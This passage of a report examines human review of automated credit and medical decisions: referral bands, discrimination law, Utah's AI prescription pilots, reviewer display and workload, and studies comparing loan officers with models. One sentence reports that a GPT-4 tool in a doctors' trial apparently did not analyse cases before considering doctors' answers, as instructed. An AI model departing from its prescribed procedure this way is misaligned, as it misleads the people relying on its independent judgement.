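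This works for a model that predicts whichever outcome is more likely, as the paper assumes, but most lenders need a much lower cut-off. In the earlier example, where the lender breaks even at a 10% probability of default, the close cases at 9% and 11% have entropies of only 0.44 and 0.50. With a threshold of 0.81, the analyst would see neither of them, and would instead review applicants the lender should clearly refuse on the model's figures. It makes more sense to build the band around the cut-off and to treat thin or conflicting data as a separate reason for referral.

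The paper's main concern is which applicants fall in the band. Groups under-represented in past lending data tend to have thinner or noisier credit histories, so the model's predictions for them are more often uncertain. Suppose 10% of all applicants fall in the band, but 25% of recent immigrants do. Under abstention, recent immigrants wait for a manual decision two and a half times as often as applicants overall, and their results depend more on which loan officer reviews the file.

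*Unequal Uncertainty* considers direct discrimination unlikely here, because entropy is too loosely connected to any protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination is more plausible. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. To justify abstention, the lender would need evidence that it reduces wrong decisions, and would have to consider less harmful alternatives, such as recalibrating the model, setting different thresholds for different groups, or using friction. Group thresholds could create legal problems too, since the Act almost never allows a lender to justify treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic.

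The paper finds friction legally preferable to abstention because every applicant goes through the same process and the analyst keeps the model's information. Whether friction leads to better decisions is a separate question, which the paper leaves open. There are four possible results when a flagged prediction reaches an analyst:

| Model's uncertain prediction | Analyst refuses | Analyst approves |
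|---|---|---|
| Likely to default | The flag may have failed to prompt any real checking | The analyst may know something the model lacks |
| Likely to repay | The override may reflect new facts, distrust of flagged cases, or prejudice | The analyst may have confirmed the prediction or simply accepted it |

Refusing an applicant whom the model favoured is the override with the greatest risk of discrimination and the hardest to check. The analyst might know that the applicant's employer is about to close, or might refuse just because the application was flagged. Since no loan is made, the lender can't see whether the applicant would have repaid, and can only look for a pattern across refusals. If analysts refuse 10 of 200 flagged approvals in one group and 30 of 200 in another, the gap is a good reason to read all 40 files, though it doesn't prove discrimination. A cautious lender could also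 require a second signature before anyone overrides a favourable prediction.

*Unequal Uncertainty* casts doubt on the expectation that approving applicants whom the model would have refused will help people about whom it has little data. It cites research by Angelova and colleagues in which most overrides were no better than random or favoured groups that already had an advantage. A few decision-makers did beat the model on both accuracy and equity, but nobody knows how to identify such people in advance.

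A referral band also misses confident mistakes. If a credit bureau attaches someone else's unpaid debt to an applicant's file, the model may estimate a 40% probability of default and refuse the application without referring it. The EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) warns against assuming that systems will hand unusual cases to a person, since many can't reliably detect cases beyond their limits. A lender that uses a band therefore also needs to check a random sample of the decisions outside it.

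Sampling is cheap, but it measures errors and does little to prevent them. If a reviewer checks 100 random decisions and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could be nearly 3%, because at a rate of 3% about one such sample in 20 would contain no mistakes. If appeals keep revealing a type of error that reviewers never find in the sample, the sample is too small or the reviewers are missing errors.

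### A review schedule that loosens

An organisation can also start with full review and relax it as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with an AI that prescribes acne treatments, made by a company called Nolla Health. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the pilot has three stages of physician review. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description of them:

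1. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve each prescription before it reaches the patient.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves an escalation or a side effect.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a slightly different version, with one doctor in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. In both versions, only the first stage is human review as this report defines it, because the later checks happen after the prescription has taken effect.

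The risks are limited because the AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments for adults and doesn't handle severe acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with the company (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) also forbids the company to disclaim liability in its terms of service for harm from the AI's output. However, Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

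The first two stages last at least four and eight weeks. To move on from each, the company needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement with the doctors, and no serious adverse events. The agreement target is a fairly good test. If the true agreement rate were 90%, the chance of reaching 95% in 100 independent cases would be about 6%. The safety target is a much weaker test at this scale, because a treatment that seriously harmed one patient in 100 would have a 37% chance of harming none of the first 100 patients. With 500 patients that chance falls below 1%, which is a strong reason to keep reviewing every case in the second stage.

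An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, starts with more reviews. Doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Counting by drug class is sensible because a system that handles blood pressure drugs well may still do badly with antidepressants. A lender could count reviews by loan type for the same reason.

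Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, warns in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that schedules that reduce human review over time make it episodic instead of continuous. These schedules are designed to do that, so the objection is strongest when there is no way to increase review again. A good schedule should increase it if the maker changes the model, agreement between reviewers and the model falls, or a new kind of patient starts using the service.

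Such a schedule would be harder for lenders to use, because a bad loan may take two years to default, while side effects from a skin cream show up within weeks. A lender that loosened its review after three months would have to base that decision almost entirely on how often its analysts had agreed with the model.

High agreement between reviewers and the AI can also be misleading. It is better to compare it with how often reviewers agree with each other than with a fixed 95% benchmark. In early data from the Doctronic pilot, the State of Utah found that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two analysts working separately agree on 88% of files but each agrees with the model on 97%, they may well be following the model.

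### Judging before or after the recommendation

Reviewers are less likely to follow the model if they commit to a view before they see its recommendation. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders in a randomised trial of 70 US doctors (*From Tool to Teammate*, 2025; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026 as *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*). The doctors worked through up to six written cases based on real patients, with help from a customised GPT-4. Twenty-seven could use the AI from the start. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical databases, then gave their answers to the AI. It produced its own analysis and a summary of where the two agreed and disagreed, and the doctors then kept or revised their answers.

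Graders who didn't know where the answers came from scored them for diagnoses, evidence and next steps. The 2025 preprint gives these averages:

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Doctors who judged first, after seeing the AI's view | 82% |
| Doctors who used the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (90% in the abstract) |

The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who judged before seeing the AI. The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance, as the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 8 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who used the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

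This is limited evidence for showing the recommendation straight away, because the AI on its own scored at least as well as either group of doctors, so following it usually helped. The trial doesn't show which order is better for catching a wrong recommendation. Lenders and hospitals need reviewers for the cases where the AI is wrong, and in the mammogram experiment described earlier, radiologists' accuracy fell sharply in such cases.

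In the trial, judging first added an average of 57 seconds per case, which could be chance, or 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions. A triage nurse with three to five minutes per patient can't spare that long, but she only has to choose a level from 1 to 5, which takes a moment once she has assessed the patient.

The trial also revealed two ways the judge-first design can fail. Some of the six doctors pasted in the case without their own answers, skipping the step that made the design different. A screen that hides the recommendation until the reviewer has entered a decision would prevent this. The AI was supposed to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the researchers saw signs in the transcripts that it was not doing so. This problem doesn't arise with an ordinary credit scorecard, but a hospital that uses a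 language model for second opinions should withhold the nurse's rating until the model has given its own.

The greatest benefit of having reviewers judge a case before they see the system's recommendation may be the record of how often they change their minds. Suppose an underwriter reviews 1,000 files and overrides the system in five. She appears to agree with it almost every time, but her first judgements might show that she initially disagreed in 80 cases and changed her mind in 75. She may have been right to do so, but the lender can now study those 75 files. If asking for a first judgement every time takes too long, the lender can initially hide the recommendation in a random tenth of cases and still collect much of this evidence.

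### What the reviewer sees

A score alone gives the reviewer nothing to check, but an experiment at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, found that adding reasons can make some errors harder to spot. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, showed 8,860 UK adults five credit decisions and paid them for correctly judging whether each was right.

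The participants saw the applicant's details, the decision and one of four randomly assigned explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, where each item came from and how the applicant compared with past applicants. The second listed only the factors the algorithm had considered, with their importance and direction. The third combined elements of the first two, and the fourth added the exact decision rule.

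Two of the five decisions were correct, and the other three were wrong refusals. In one, the algorithm's data showed a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. In another, the algorithm relied entirely on past debt collections and ignored the applicant's £180,000 income and low use of credit. In the last, it did not account for relevant facts, including an income of £280,000. The table shows the share of people who judged correctly when given the full list of data, and the change in percentage points with each of the other explanations.

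| Decision | All available data | Main factors | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal based on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

With the decision rule in front of them, only about 31% of people noticed that the algorithm had ignored relevant facts, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

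Belton and colleagues suggest that errors may be harder to notice when there is more to read, or that a clear account of the rule may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed it instead of whether it makes sense. The decision-rule result fits the second possibility well, because the people who saw the rule did much worse on faulty logic than those who saw the same explanation without it. They were also more confident than the people who saw only the data, so a lender can't rely on asking reviewers whether an explanation helps.

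The researchers asked ordinary consumers to imagine themselves as the applicant. A loan officer would probably be quicker to see that a £280,000 income matters. But three of the five decisions were wrong, and participants knew that the algorithm could make errors. Errors may be rare in a real queue, so a tired analyst has less reason to expect one.

For lenders, the results suggest showing the analyst the whole file first, then the model's reasons and a list of the available data that the model did not use. Software can compare the application with the credit bureau's data and highlight mismatches, so the analyst can focus on whether the decision makes sense. In triage, the patient is the nurse's fullest source of information, and a crowded screen can draw her attention away from the patient.

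The EDPS recommends showing confidence scores. *Unequal Uncertainty* points out that people often misread uncertainty, so the scores need explaining. Flags also lose their effect if they appear too often. If a lender flags 60% of its files, its analysts learn very little from each flag.

An organisation has to test the display on several kinds of wrong recommendation to find out whether it works. If reviewers catch mistyped incomes but never question the model's logic, the information on the screen is probably part of the reason. Showing refused applicants the model's reasons raises different issues, which belong with the evidence on credit decisions.

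### Who reviews, and under what conditions

A reviewer should be able to make the decision without the system. Someone who has never underwritten a loan can check that the form is complete, but has little basis for disagreeing with the score. Underwriting skill can fade with disuse, so a bank that automates most of its lending needs to keep its analysts in practice, for instance by having them decide some applications unaided.

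The organisation also has to decide what the reviewer is for. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied consumer lending through desk research, roundtables and expert interviews. They draw on a list by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and colleagues of nine roles that a person can play in an automated process, including correcting errors, protecting the applicant's dignity, helping people use the system, slowing it down and taking the blame. Züger and colleagues add the role of handling special cases, such as the parent on leave whose mortgage application needed a person to understand it. An analyst in that role needs time to phone employers, which a reviewer who only catches typing errors would not need.

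Züger and colleagues also collect factors from earlier research that affect how well a reviewer does the job: workload, stress, fatigue, awareness of the situation, attitude to risk, conflicting goals and the way the system frames the choice. People respond differently to the same stress, so a workload that suits one analyst may overwhelm another. Goals can also differ between levels of an organisation. For example, a board may want careful lending while front-desk staff worry about customers waiting for an answer.

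The EDPS lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that are often wrong. The right-hand column below gives a practical response to each for a lender or hospital.

| Mistaken assumption | Practical response |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions it was built for | Refer cases unlike the training data, such as a new type of loan or patients in an outbreak |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Check a sample outside the referral band |
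| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | Sometimes hide the recommendation until the reviewer has decided |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Look for signs of real assessment in the file |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | Put it in writing, and make managers explain any reversal of an override |
| People and machines work better together | Compare the combination with each alone |
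| Reviewers have the means to override | Make overriding as quick as agreeing |
| Explanations improve oversight | Test them on wrong recommendations |
| Oversight can make up for the system's faults | Fix recurring errors in the model |
| Reviewers know what to do | Give them worked examples of when to override |
| Reviewers are able to do it | Set caseloads by timing careful reviews |
| Reviewers have the right intentions | Avoid bonuses for speed or for the number of loans approved |

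Reviewers with formal authority to override an algorithm may have little practical ability to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Client advisers could override it, but the EDPS describes heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

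Reviewers may also hesitate to override the system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to be right. If an analyst approves a loan against the recommendation and the borrower defaults, she is blamed, but if she follows a bad recommendation, the blame falls at least partly on the model. Managers can reduce this imbalance by examining as many agreements as overrides and judging each on what the reviewer knew at the time. They should also avoid using reviewers to deflect blame for the system's failures. The EDPS borrows Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs this blame, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

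Time limits are easier to set. If a careful analyst needs 12 minutes for a referred file, she can review 35 in a seven-hour day. If the bank sends her 60, she has seven minutes for each and must either skim or let a backlog build. Many very short reviews late in the afternoon usually mean that she is skimming.

Training should include examples of known errors. The three wrong refusals in the FCA experiment would make a good first lesson for loan officers. For triage nurses, the equivalents might be a mistyped pulse, a suggestion that rests too heavily on one vital sign, and a patient who looks much sicker than a nurse would expect from the numbers. Trainers can explain these examples afterwards, unlike the seeded cases that auditors slip into a real queue.

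### What to record

The record should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct the review. At a minimum, it should include what the reviewer saw, the model version, the recommendation, the decision, the reason for the decision and the time. It should hold a copy of the applicant's data rather than a link to the current file, because the data may change after the decision. The model version is needed because an update can give the same applicant a different score.

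The record should also include an identifier for the reviewer and, if the process asks for one, the reviewer's first judgement. The organisation can then see whether some reviewers defer to the model more than others, and perhaps find the few whose overrides improve on its recommendations.

*Unequal Uncertainty* mentions requiring reviewers to document their reasons for overriding as one safeguard against biased overrides, but this requirement can also discourage good overrides. If agreeing takes one click and overriding takes a paragraph, a busy reviewer will agree more often. Asking for a sentence in both cases removes most of this incentive. Standard codes are easier to count, but free text is better evidence that someone read the file. A short code with one specific fact, such as "income: returns to full salary in February", makes reasons easier to count and gives some evidence that the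 reviewer read the file.

The two records below are fictional. The loan record continues the example of the parent on leave, with an assumed cut-off of 10%. The triage record continues the example of the woman with abdominal pain, and in it the nurse notices signs that the tool has no data field for.

| Field | Loan decision | Triage decision |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Mortgage application from a parent on leave | Woman of 45 with moderate abdominal pain |
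| Reason for review | Score in the referral band, 8% to 12% probability of default | A nurse assesses every patient |
| Model version | Scorecard 4.2 | Triage tool 2.1 |
| What the reviewer saw first | Application, credit bureau report, 12 months of bank statements | The patient, her history and vital signs, including a pulse of 112 |
| First judgement | Approve, 10:16 | Level 2, 14:06 |
| Recommendation, shown afterwards | Refuse; 11.4% probability of default; income has fallen and repayments are high relative to it | Level 3; admission fairly likely, critical care and emergency surgery unlikely |
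| Further checks | Employer confirms return to full-time work on 1 February; earlier payslips show €3,900 a month | Second pulse reading of 116 |
| Final decision | Approve (override), 10:24 | Level 2 (override), 14:07 |
| Reason | The model treated leave pay as permanent. On the usual salary, the €1,130 repayment takes 29% of income. | Pale, sweating and guarding her abdomen, so high-risk under the ESI's second question |
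| Reviewer | Risk analyst 17, authorised to approve up to €400,000 | Triage nurse 8 |
| Time spent | 20 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Outcome | Check repayments in December 2028 | Emergency surgery at 16:50 for a perforated ulcer; added the next day |

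## Does human review improve credit decisions?

Human review improves lending only if the overrides that correct mistakes are worth more than the overrides that introduce them. The loan in the earlier example breaks even at a 10% probability of default, so when a loan officer approves applicants the model would have refused, nine in ten of them must repay for the lender to break even. Her refusals of applicants the model would have approved break even if one in ten of those applicants would have defaulted.

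Few studies measure this balance directly. Several instead compare people with machines. To use the most detailed data from a working lender, researchers must estimate what the lender would have earned without its reviewers.

### Underwriters against an automated system

In 2013, one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States began randomly assigning each loan application, with equal odds, to a human underwriter or to an automated system that made the decision itself. About two million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to about 140,000 loans. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found that the system's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the underwriters' loans and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

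Both figures are relative. The underwriters' loans made an average profit of 26.4% of the sum lent, and the system's made 2.7 percentage points more. The system's default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower. Jansen and colleagues describe the system as an equation that estimated default risk, with weights from a regression. The underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate.

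People and the system did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The system did better on complex ones, where one might expect human judgement to help most. Underwriters' incentives explain part of the difference. Underwriters bid against other lenders for each loan, and this lender restricted risky borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Its underwriters favoured risky borrowers just below that threshold and offered them lower interest rates. After three years, the system's loans in this group had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters', according to Jansen and colleagues.

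Most of the loans had not reached the end of their term when the data ended, so the researchers estimated the remaining profit. This probably matters little, because the gap was still 2.5 points among the roughly 18,900 loans whose full term fell within the study. A bigger limitation is that the figures are per loan. The system charged 0.44 percentage points more interest on average, and higher rates can lose bids, so a lender would also want to know how many loans each side won.

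This experiment does not measure the effect of human review, because nobody reviewed the system's decisions. Suppose the system gets 10 of 100 applications wrong and an underwriter working alone gets 15 wrong. If she reviews the system's decisions, corrects six errors and introduces two, six decisions will be wrong, fewer than either would get wrong alone. If she corrects two and introduces six, 14 will be wrong. The lender can't tell from her error rate when working alone which result to expect.

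The experiment also took place in stable economic conditions. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, studied US car loans made between January 2018 and December 2022, before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. At two lenders, Nissan Finance and Volkswagen Financial Services, borrowers just above certain credit scores were more likely to get an automated decision than similar borrowers just below them. Before the pandemic, automated and human underwriting performed about equally well near these scores. After it began, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within 12 months and 14.3 points more likely within 36.

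The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Only 2.7% of the loans in the sample defaulted within 36 months, and in the main estimates, crossing the threshold raised the chance of automation by only about 8 percentage points, so the method turns a small difference in defaults into a very large one. The direction is plausible because underwriters made smaller loans for shorter terms when the economy changed, while the models kept applying patterns from before the pandemic.

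Khoei's study is closer to the referral band described earlier than the 2013 experiment is, because these lenders' systems decide the clear cases and pass others to an analyst. But the analysts assess those files independently, without seeing all the factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. The study therefore supports keeping people who can underwrite, but provides less evidence about whether they are good at reviewing a model's advice.

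### Reviewers who know nothing extra

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested how well professionals use that advice. In October and November 2024, they gave 149 American loan specialists simplified versions of real applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender. The specialists approved or refused each one and earned a 10-cent bonus for every correct decision. They made ten decisions with each of five kinds of help, in random order.

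In one of the five conditions, the AI gave no help. In another, it gave its estimate of the probability that the applicant would repay on time. In each of the other three, it gave only a yes or no, depending on whether that probability was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

| Who decided, with what help | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Specialist, no AI | 68% |
| Specialist, with the AI's probability | 70% |
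| Specialist, yes or no at 30% | 69% |
| Specialist, yes or no at 50% | 74% |
| Specialist, yes or no at 70% | 67% |
| AI alone | 82% |

Approving every application would have been right 66% of the time. Specialists who saw the AI's probability were right only slightly more often, and the difference between their accuracy and that of specialists without AI could be due to chance. Even with the best kind of help, specialists were 8 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone.

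The AI had all the information in the files that the specialists saw, so their best strategy was to agree with it every time, but they gave too much weight to their own reading. The yes or no recommendation with a 50% cutoff probably worked better because it left less room for this. A specialist who dislikes an application can dismiss a 55% chance of repayment more easily than a "yes".

A lender should not copy the 50% line, which suited the experiment because wrong approvals and wrong refusals cost the specialists the same. For the loan that breaks even at a 10% chance of default, the equivalent line is a 90% chance of repayment. Placement matters because badly placed lines in the experiment led to no better results than having no AI.

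The test also put the specialists at a disadvantage. In the yes-or-no condition that worked best, they spent well under a minute on each file. They could not telephone anyone and had only a handful of facts, such as income, age, time in the job and credit scores. This left out soft information, which is the main reason for having a loan officer. The test is still a fair one for reviews that consist of rereading the model's inputs. Under the example in the ICO's draft guidance, reviewing the same data as the system may be enough to count as meaningful involvement. A lender could therefore pay for a review that satisfies the regulator but makes its decisions less accurate.

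### A lender that brought its loan officers back

An earlier study, *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2022), suggests how people and models might divide the work. It found that a machine learning model substantially outperformed loan officers at processing hard information, meaning facts that fit easily into data fields. The officers could handle only a few of the useful items and concentrated on striking ones, such as a large jump in cash flow. But they used these as red flags to decide where to look for soft information, which people are better at finding.

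A small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province has tried several ways of combining human and AI judgment. Loan officers made its decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer offset high risk by charging more, and growing competition was pushing the company towards borrowers whose data were less informative.

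*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies the loans that a lending company approved in 2024. The company's AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who talks online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who collected the application. The loan officer makes the final decision and must write down the reasons.

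The AI had recommended refusing 60.9% of the loans that the officers approved. The officers also set higher credit limits than the AI recommended (¥161,846 on average against ¥126,947), lower interest rates (14.5% against 18.2%) and longer terms (about 25 months against 17).

On 18,490 loans, 24 officers raised profit by an average of 0.209% of the sum lent, compared with what the researchers estimate the AI's terms would have produced. That is ¥209 on a loan of ¥100,000, before the staff cost of the meeting. The effect varied widely between loans, with a standard deviation of 6.164%, and the officers reduced the profit on about 43% of them. After the researchers trimmed the extremes, the worst decision lost 23.6% of the sum lent and the best gained 11.4%.

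Chen and colleagues therefore focus on how good decisions differ from bad ones. The table converts their results into yuan per ¥100,000 lent. Each figure is the difference between loans with a given feature and loans without it.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +¥370 |
| Comment discusses the business's prospects | 14% | +¥220 |
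| Borrower's family will support the borrower | 13% | +¥460 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +¥440 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +¥220 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −¥1,000 |
| Customer officer works in a remote region | 13% | −¥600 |
| Officer is behind on approvals that day | 41% | −¥700 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38% | −¥1,470 |
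| Officer asked for documents the AI had processed | 18% | −¥480 |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | 26% | −¥230 |
| Officer approved the loan close to a holiday | 5% | −¥380 |

The first five rows contain signs of soft information. One officer noted that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another established that a borrower's debts had risen because of renovations to the family home, which were now finished. A model given only the rising debt would probably score the borrower lower. However, these comments justify approvals, so an officer who has already decided to lend has a reason to record every favourable fact.

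The evidence on personal ties is stronger because the company assigns applications at random, so officers did not choose borrowers from their own province. The harm from a shared background, most likely due to leniency, outweighed any help it gave officers in judging borrowers.

Targets also made decisions worse. The number of approvals was an important measure of officers' performance, and a large screen in the meeting room showed them how their colleagues were doing. Officers who had approved fewer loans than usual for that time of day made worse decisions. In remote regions, the problem may have started before the review. Loan officers are supposed to visit customer officers to check that they describe borrowers honestly, but long journeys make these visits less likely.

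The researchers treat two of the rows as signs of algorithm aversion: loans to borrowers who also owe money elsewhere, and requests for documents that the AI had already processed. Both are imperfect measures, because borrowers with several loans are harder for anyone to assess, and an officer who asks for a bank statement may just be checking the data, as regulators want reviewers to do. The figures for peak hours and holidays are consistent with the idea that tired people make bad decisions, but these effects are among the smaller ones in the table.

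On 1 July 2024, the company began basing its evaluation of officers half on the number of loans approved and half on the default rate for loans from the previous 12 months. In the following six months, comments about business prospects and family support were associated with larger gains than before. Shared origins and remote regions no longer made a significant difference. But falling behind colleagues still did harm, the two signs of algorithm aversion did more harm than before, and an effect of fatigue appeared in the results. Officers who are held accountable for defaults may check more and trust the AI less. However, the new pay rule may not explain all of these changes, because the company had no comparison group and separated the loan department from the one that finds borrowers at about the same time.

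### How solid is the average gain?

The average gain of 0.209% depends on an estimate of what the company would have earned by following the AI's recommendations. Chen and colleagues assume that a borrower with a smaller credit limit would have borrowed proportionally less and repaid in the same way. In their example, the AI recommended a limit of ¥100,000 at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved ¥200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower took ¥100,000, and the company made ¥5,933. The researchers assume that under the AI's limit the borrower would have taken ¥50,000 and the company would have made ¥3,491. They credit the officer with the difference of ¥2,442, or 2.44% of the amount lent.

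But the officer's loan earned 5.9% of the sum lent, while the loan the AI recommended would have earned 7.0%. If the company could have lent the other ¥50,000 to someone else on similar terms, it would have made about ¥6,982 by following the AI, about ¥1,050 more than it made from the officer's loan. The officer's decision was more profitable only if the other ¥50,000 would have earned less than ¥2,442, or about 4.9%.

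The same problem affects the average, because the measured gain comes mainly from differences in loan size. Average profit was about 8.1% of the average credit limit under the officers' decisions and 9.5% under the AI's. Larger loans at lower rates can be good business for a lender with money to spare, but these officers may have reduced profits if the lender has to ration its funds.

The loans that the AI recommended refusing are even harder to judge. The researchers assume that the company would have lent the money to other borrowers at the previous month's average rate, but they calculate the repayments from what the actual borrower repaid. This can understate the AI's performance, because it ignores the benefit of avoiding a bad borrower, or overstate it, because it counts profit from good borrowers whom the AI would have turned away. Officers overrode a refusal in three-fifths of the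 sample, but the study can't show how often they were right to do so.

Very few borrowers in the sample failed to repay the principal. China does not allow personal bankruptcy, and the company's collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates to shame the borrower into paying. In a country that forbids such methods, approving so many applicants against the model's recommendation could have much worse results.

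Finally, the sample contains only approved loans, because privacy law prevents the company from keeping data on rejected applicants. Chen and colleagues argue that this does not bias the comparison because, according to the company, officers rarely refuse anyone the AI would approve, so the missing cases are those that both rejected. This argument is reasonable for profit. But officers also spend half an hour on each applicant they refuse, so the gain per meeting must be smaller than the gain per loan. The data also cannot show whether officers sometimes turn down good applicants whom the AI would approve, which is the kind of override with the greatest risk of discrimination.

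The differences between loans are more reliable than the average, because an error in the AI's hypothetical profit distorts them only if it is larger for some kinds of loan than for others. The researchers repeated the analysis assuming that borrowers would have taken the same amount whenever the AI's limit allowed it. All three measures of ties, supervision and targets remained significant, as did two of the five measures of soft information and one of the four measures of algorithm aversion and fatigue. The evidence that personal ties and approval targets make officers' decisions worse is therefore the strongest in the study, while the evidence that fatigue does so is among the weakest.

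### An experiment with a slider

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) made a direct comparison by giving some lenders more discretion than others. The 428 lenders were companies that supply goods to other businesses and let them pay later, an arrangement called trade credit. All used a platform whose model recommended a credit limit for each customer. A random half also received a slider for adjusting the limit to reflect their own expertise and private information.

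Customers of the lenders with the slider later paid more promptly and had better credit scores. However, the reduction in credit risk came entirely from private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. The slider made no difference for private firms with social media accounts, apparently because the model could learn enough from public information about them to replace what the supplier knew.

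Where several lenders competed for the same customer, the slider made credit risk worse, but those lenders later received more orders. They may have accepted extra risk to win sales, which would count as a mistake under a model trained only to predict late payment. A bank has no goods to sell, so it has less to gain from this kind of override.

This is good evidence that discretion can help, because lenders received the slider at random. But the comparison is between more and less discretion, since lenders without the slider could still depart from the recommendation. Trade credit is also short-term and carries no explicit interest rate. And models have improved since 2019, so there are probably fewer borrowers about whom a supplier has information that the model lacks.

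### Disagreeing at the right time

An evaluator who disagrees more often will catch more of an algorithm's mistakes, but will also reject more of its correct advice. Suppose an algorithm gets 50 of 1,000 applications wrong. An evaluator who overrides it 40 times might correct 30 mistakes and add 10, leaving 30 in total. One who overrides it 200 times might correct 45 but add 155, leaving 160.

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, studied this question in a field experiment on loan applications. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw the algorithm's reasons or did not. The evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, though the size of the improvement varied across the four combinations.

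In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from a fairly small number of cases. Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons made their overrides more selective and more likely to be correct, but not much more frequent. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. The improvement came mainly from fewer wrong refusals, without a significant rise in approvals of people who later defaulted.

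The most useful trigger was what the researchers call algorithm self-contradiction, when the reasons do not seem to fit together or to fit the case. For example, the system might recommend refusing an applicant whose listed factors are nearly all favourable. This may explain why reasons helped here, whereas the FCA found that they made faulty logic harder to spot. Consumers in the FCA's experiment saw tidy explanations of a bad rule, which would look wrong only to a reader who also considered what the rule left out.

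Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a related result from a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. The combination led them to rethink cases and notice connections in the data that they had overlooked, and it reduced gender bias. The two studies share two authors, so their findings are not fully independent.

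Both studies fit the advice to show an analyst the whole file as well as the model's reasons. They seem to conflict with the finding that specialists did best with a bare yes or no, but those specialists had nothing to check the AI against. A bare yes or no suits a reviewer who should nearly always agree with the AI, and reasons are worth adding when the reviewer has enough information to challenge them. Only evaluators saw the reasons in these studies, so neither settles whether lenders should also show them to refused applicants.

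### Whether reviewers stop a biased model

EU law relies on human oversight partly to prevent discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether it does in an experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals, about half of them in banking, in Germany and Italy between June and August 2023. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the results.

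The applicants were members of the public, not borrowers, and all 528 had played games for money that February. In the lending game, each received the equivalent of €4.30, an investment tripled it, and the applicant chose how much to return to the lender. In the hiring game, they added up numbers for five minutes. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" AI's inputs included gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" AI used neither gender nor nationality.

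Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to or hire. The applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score were on the screen. The researchers assigned the professionals at random to three groups:

- 460 decided without AI;
- 474 received recommendations from the fair AI;
- 477 received recommendations from the generic AI.

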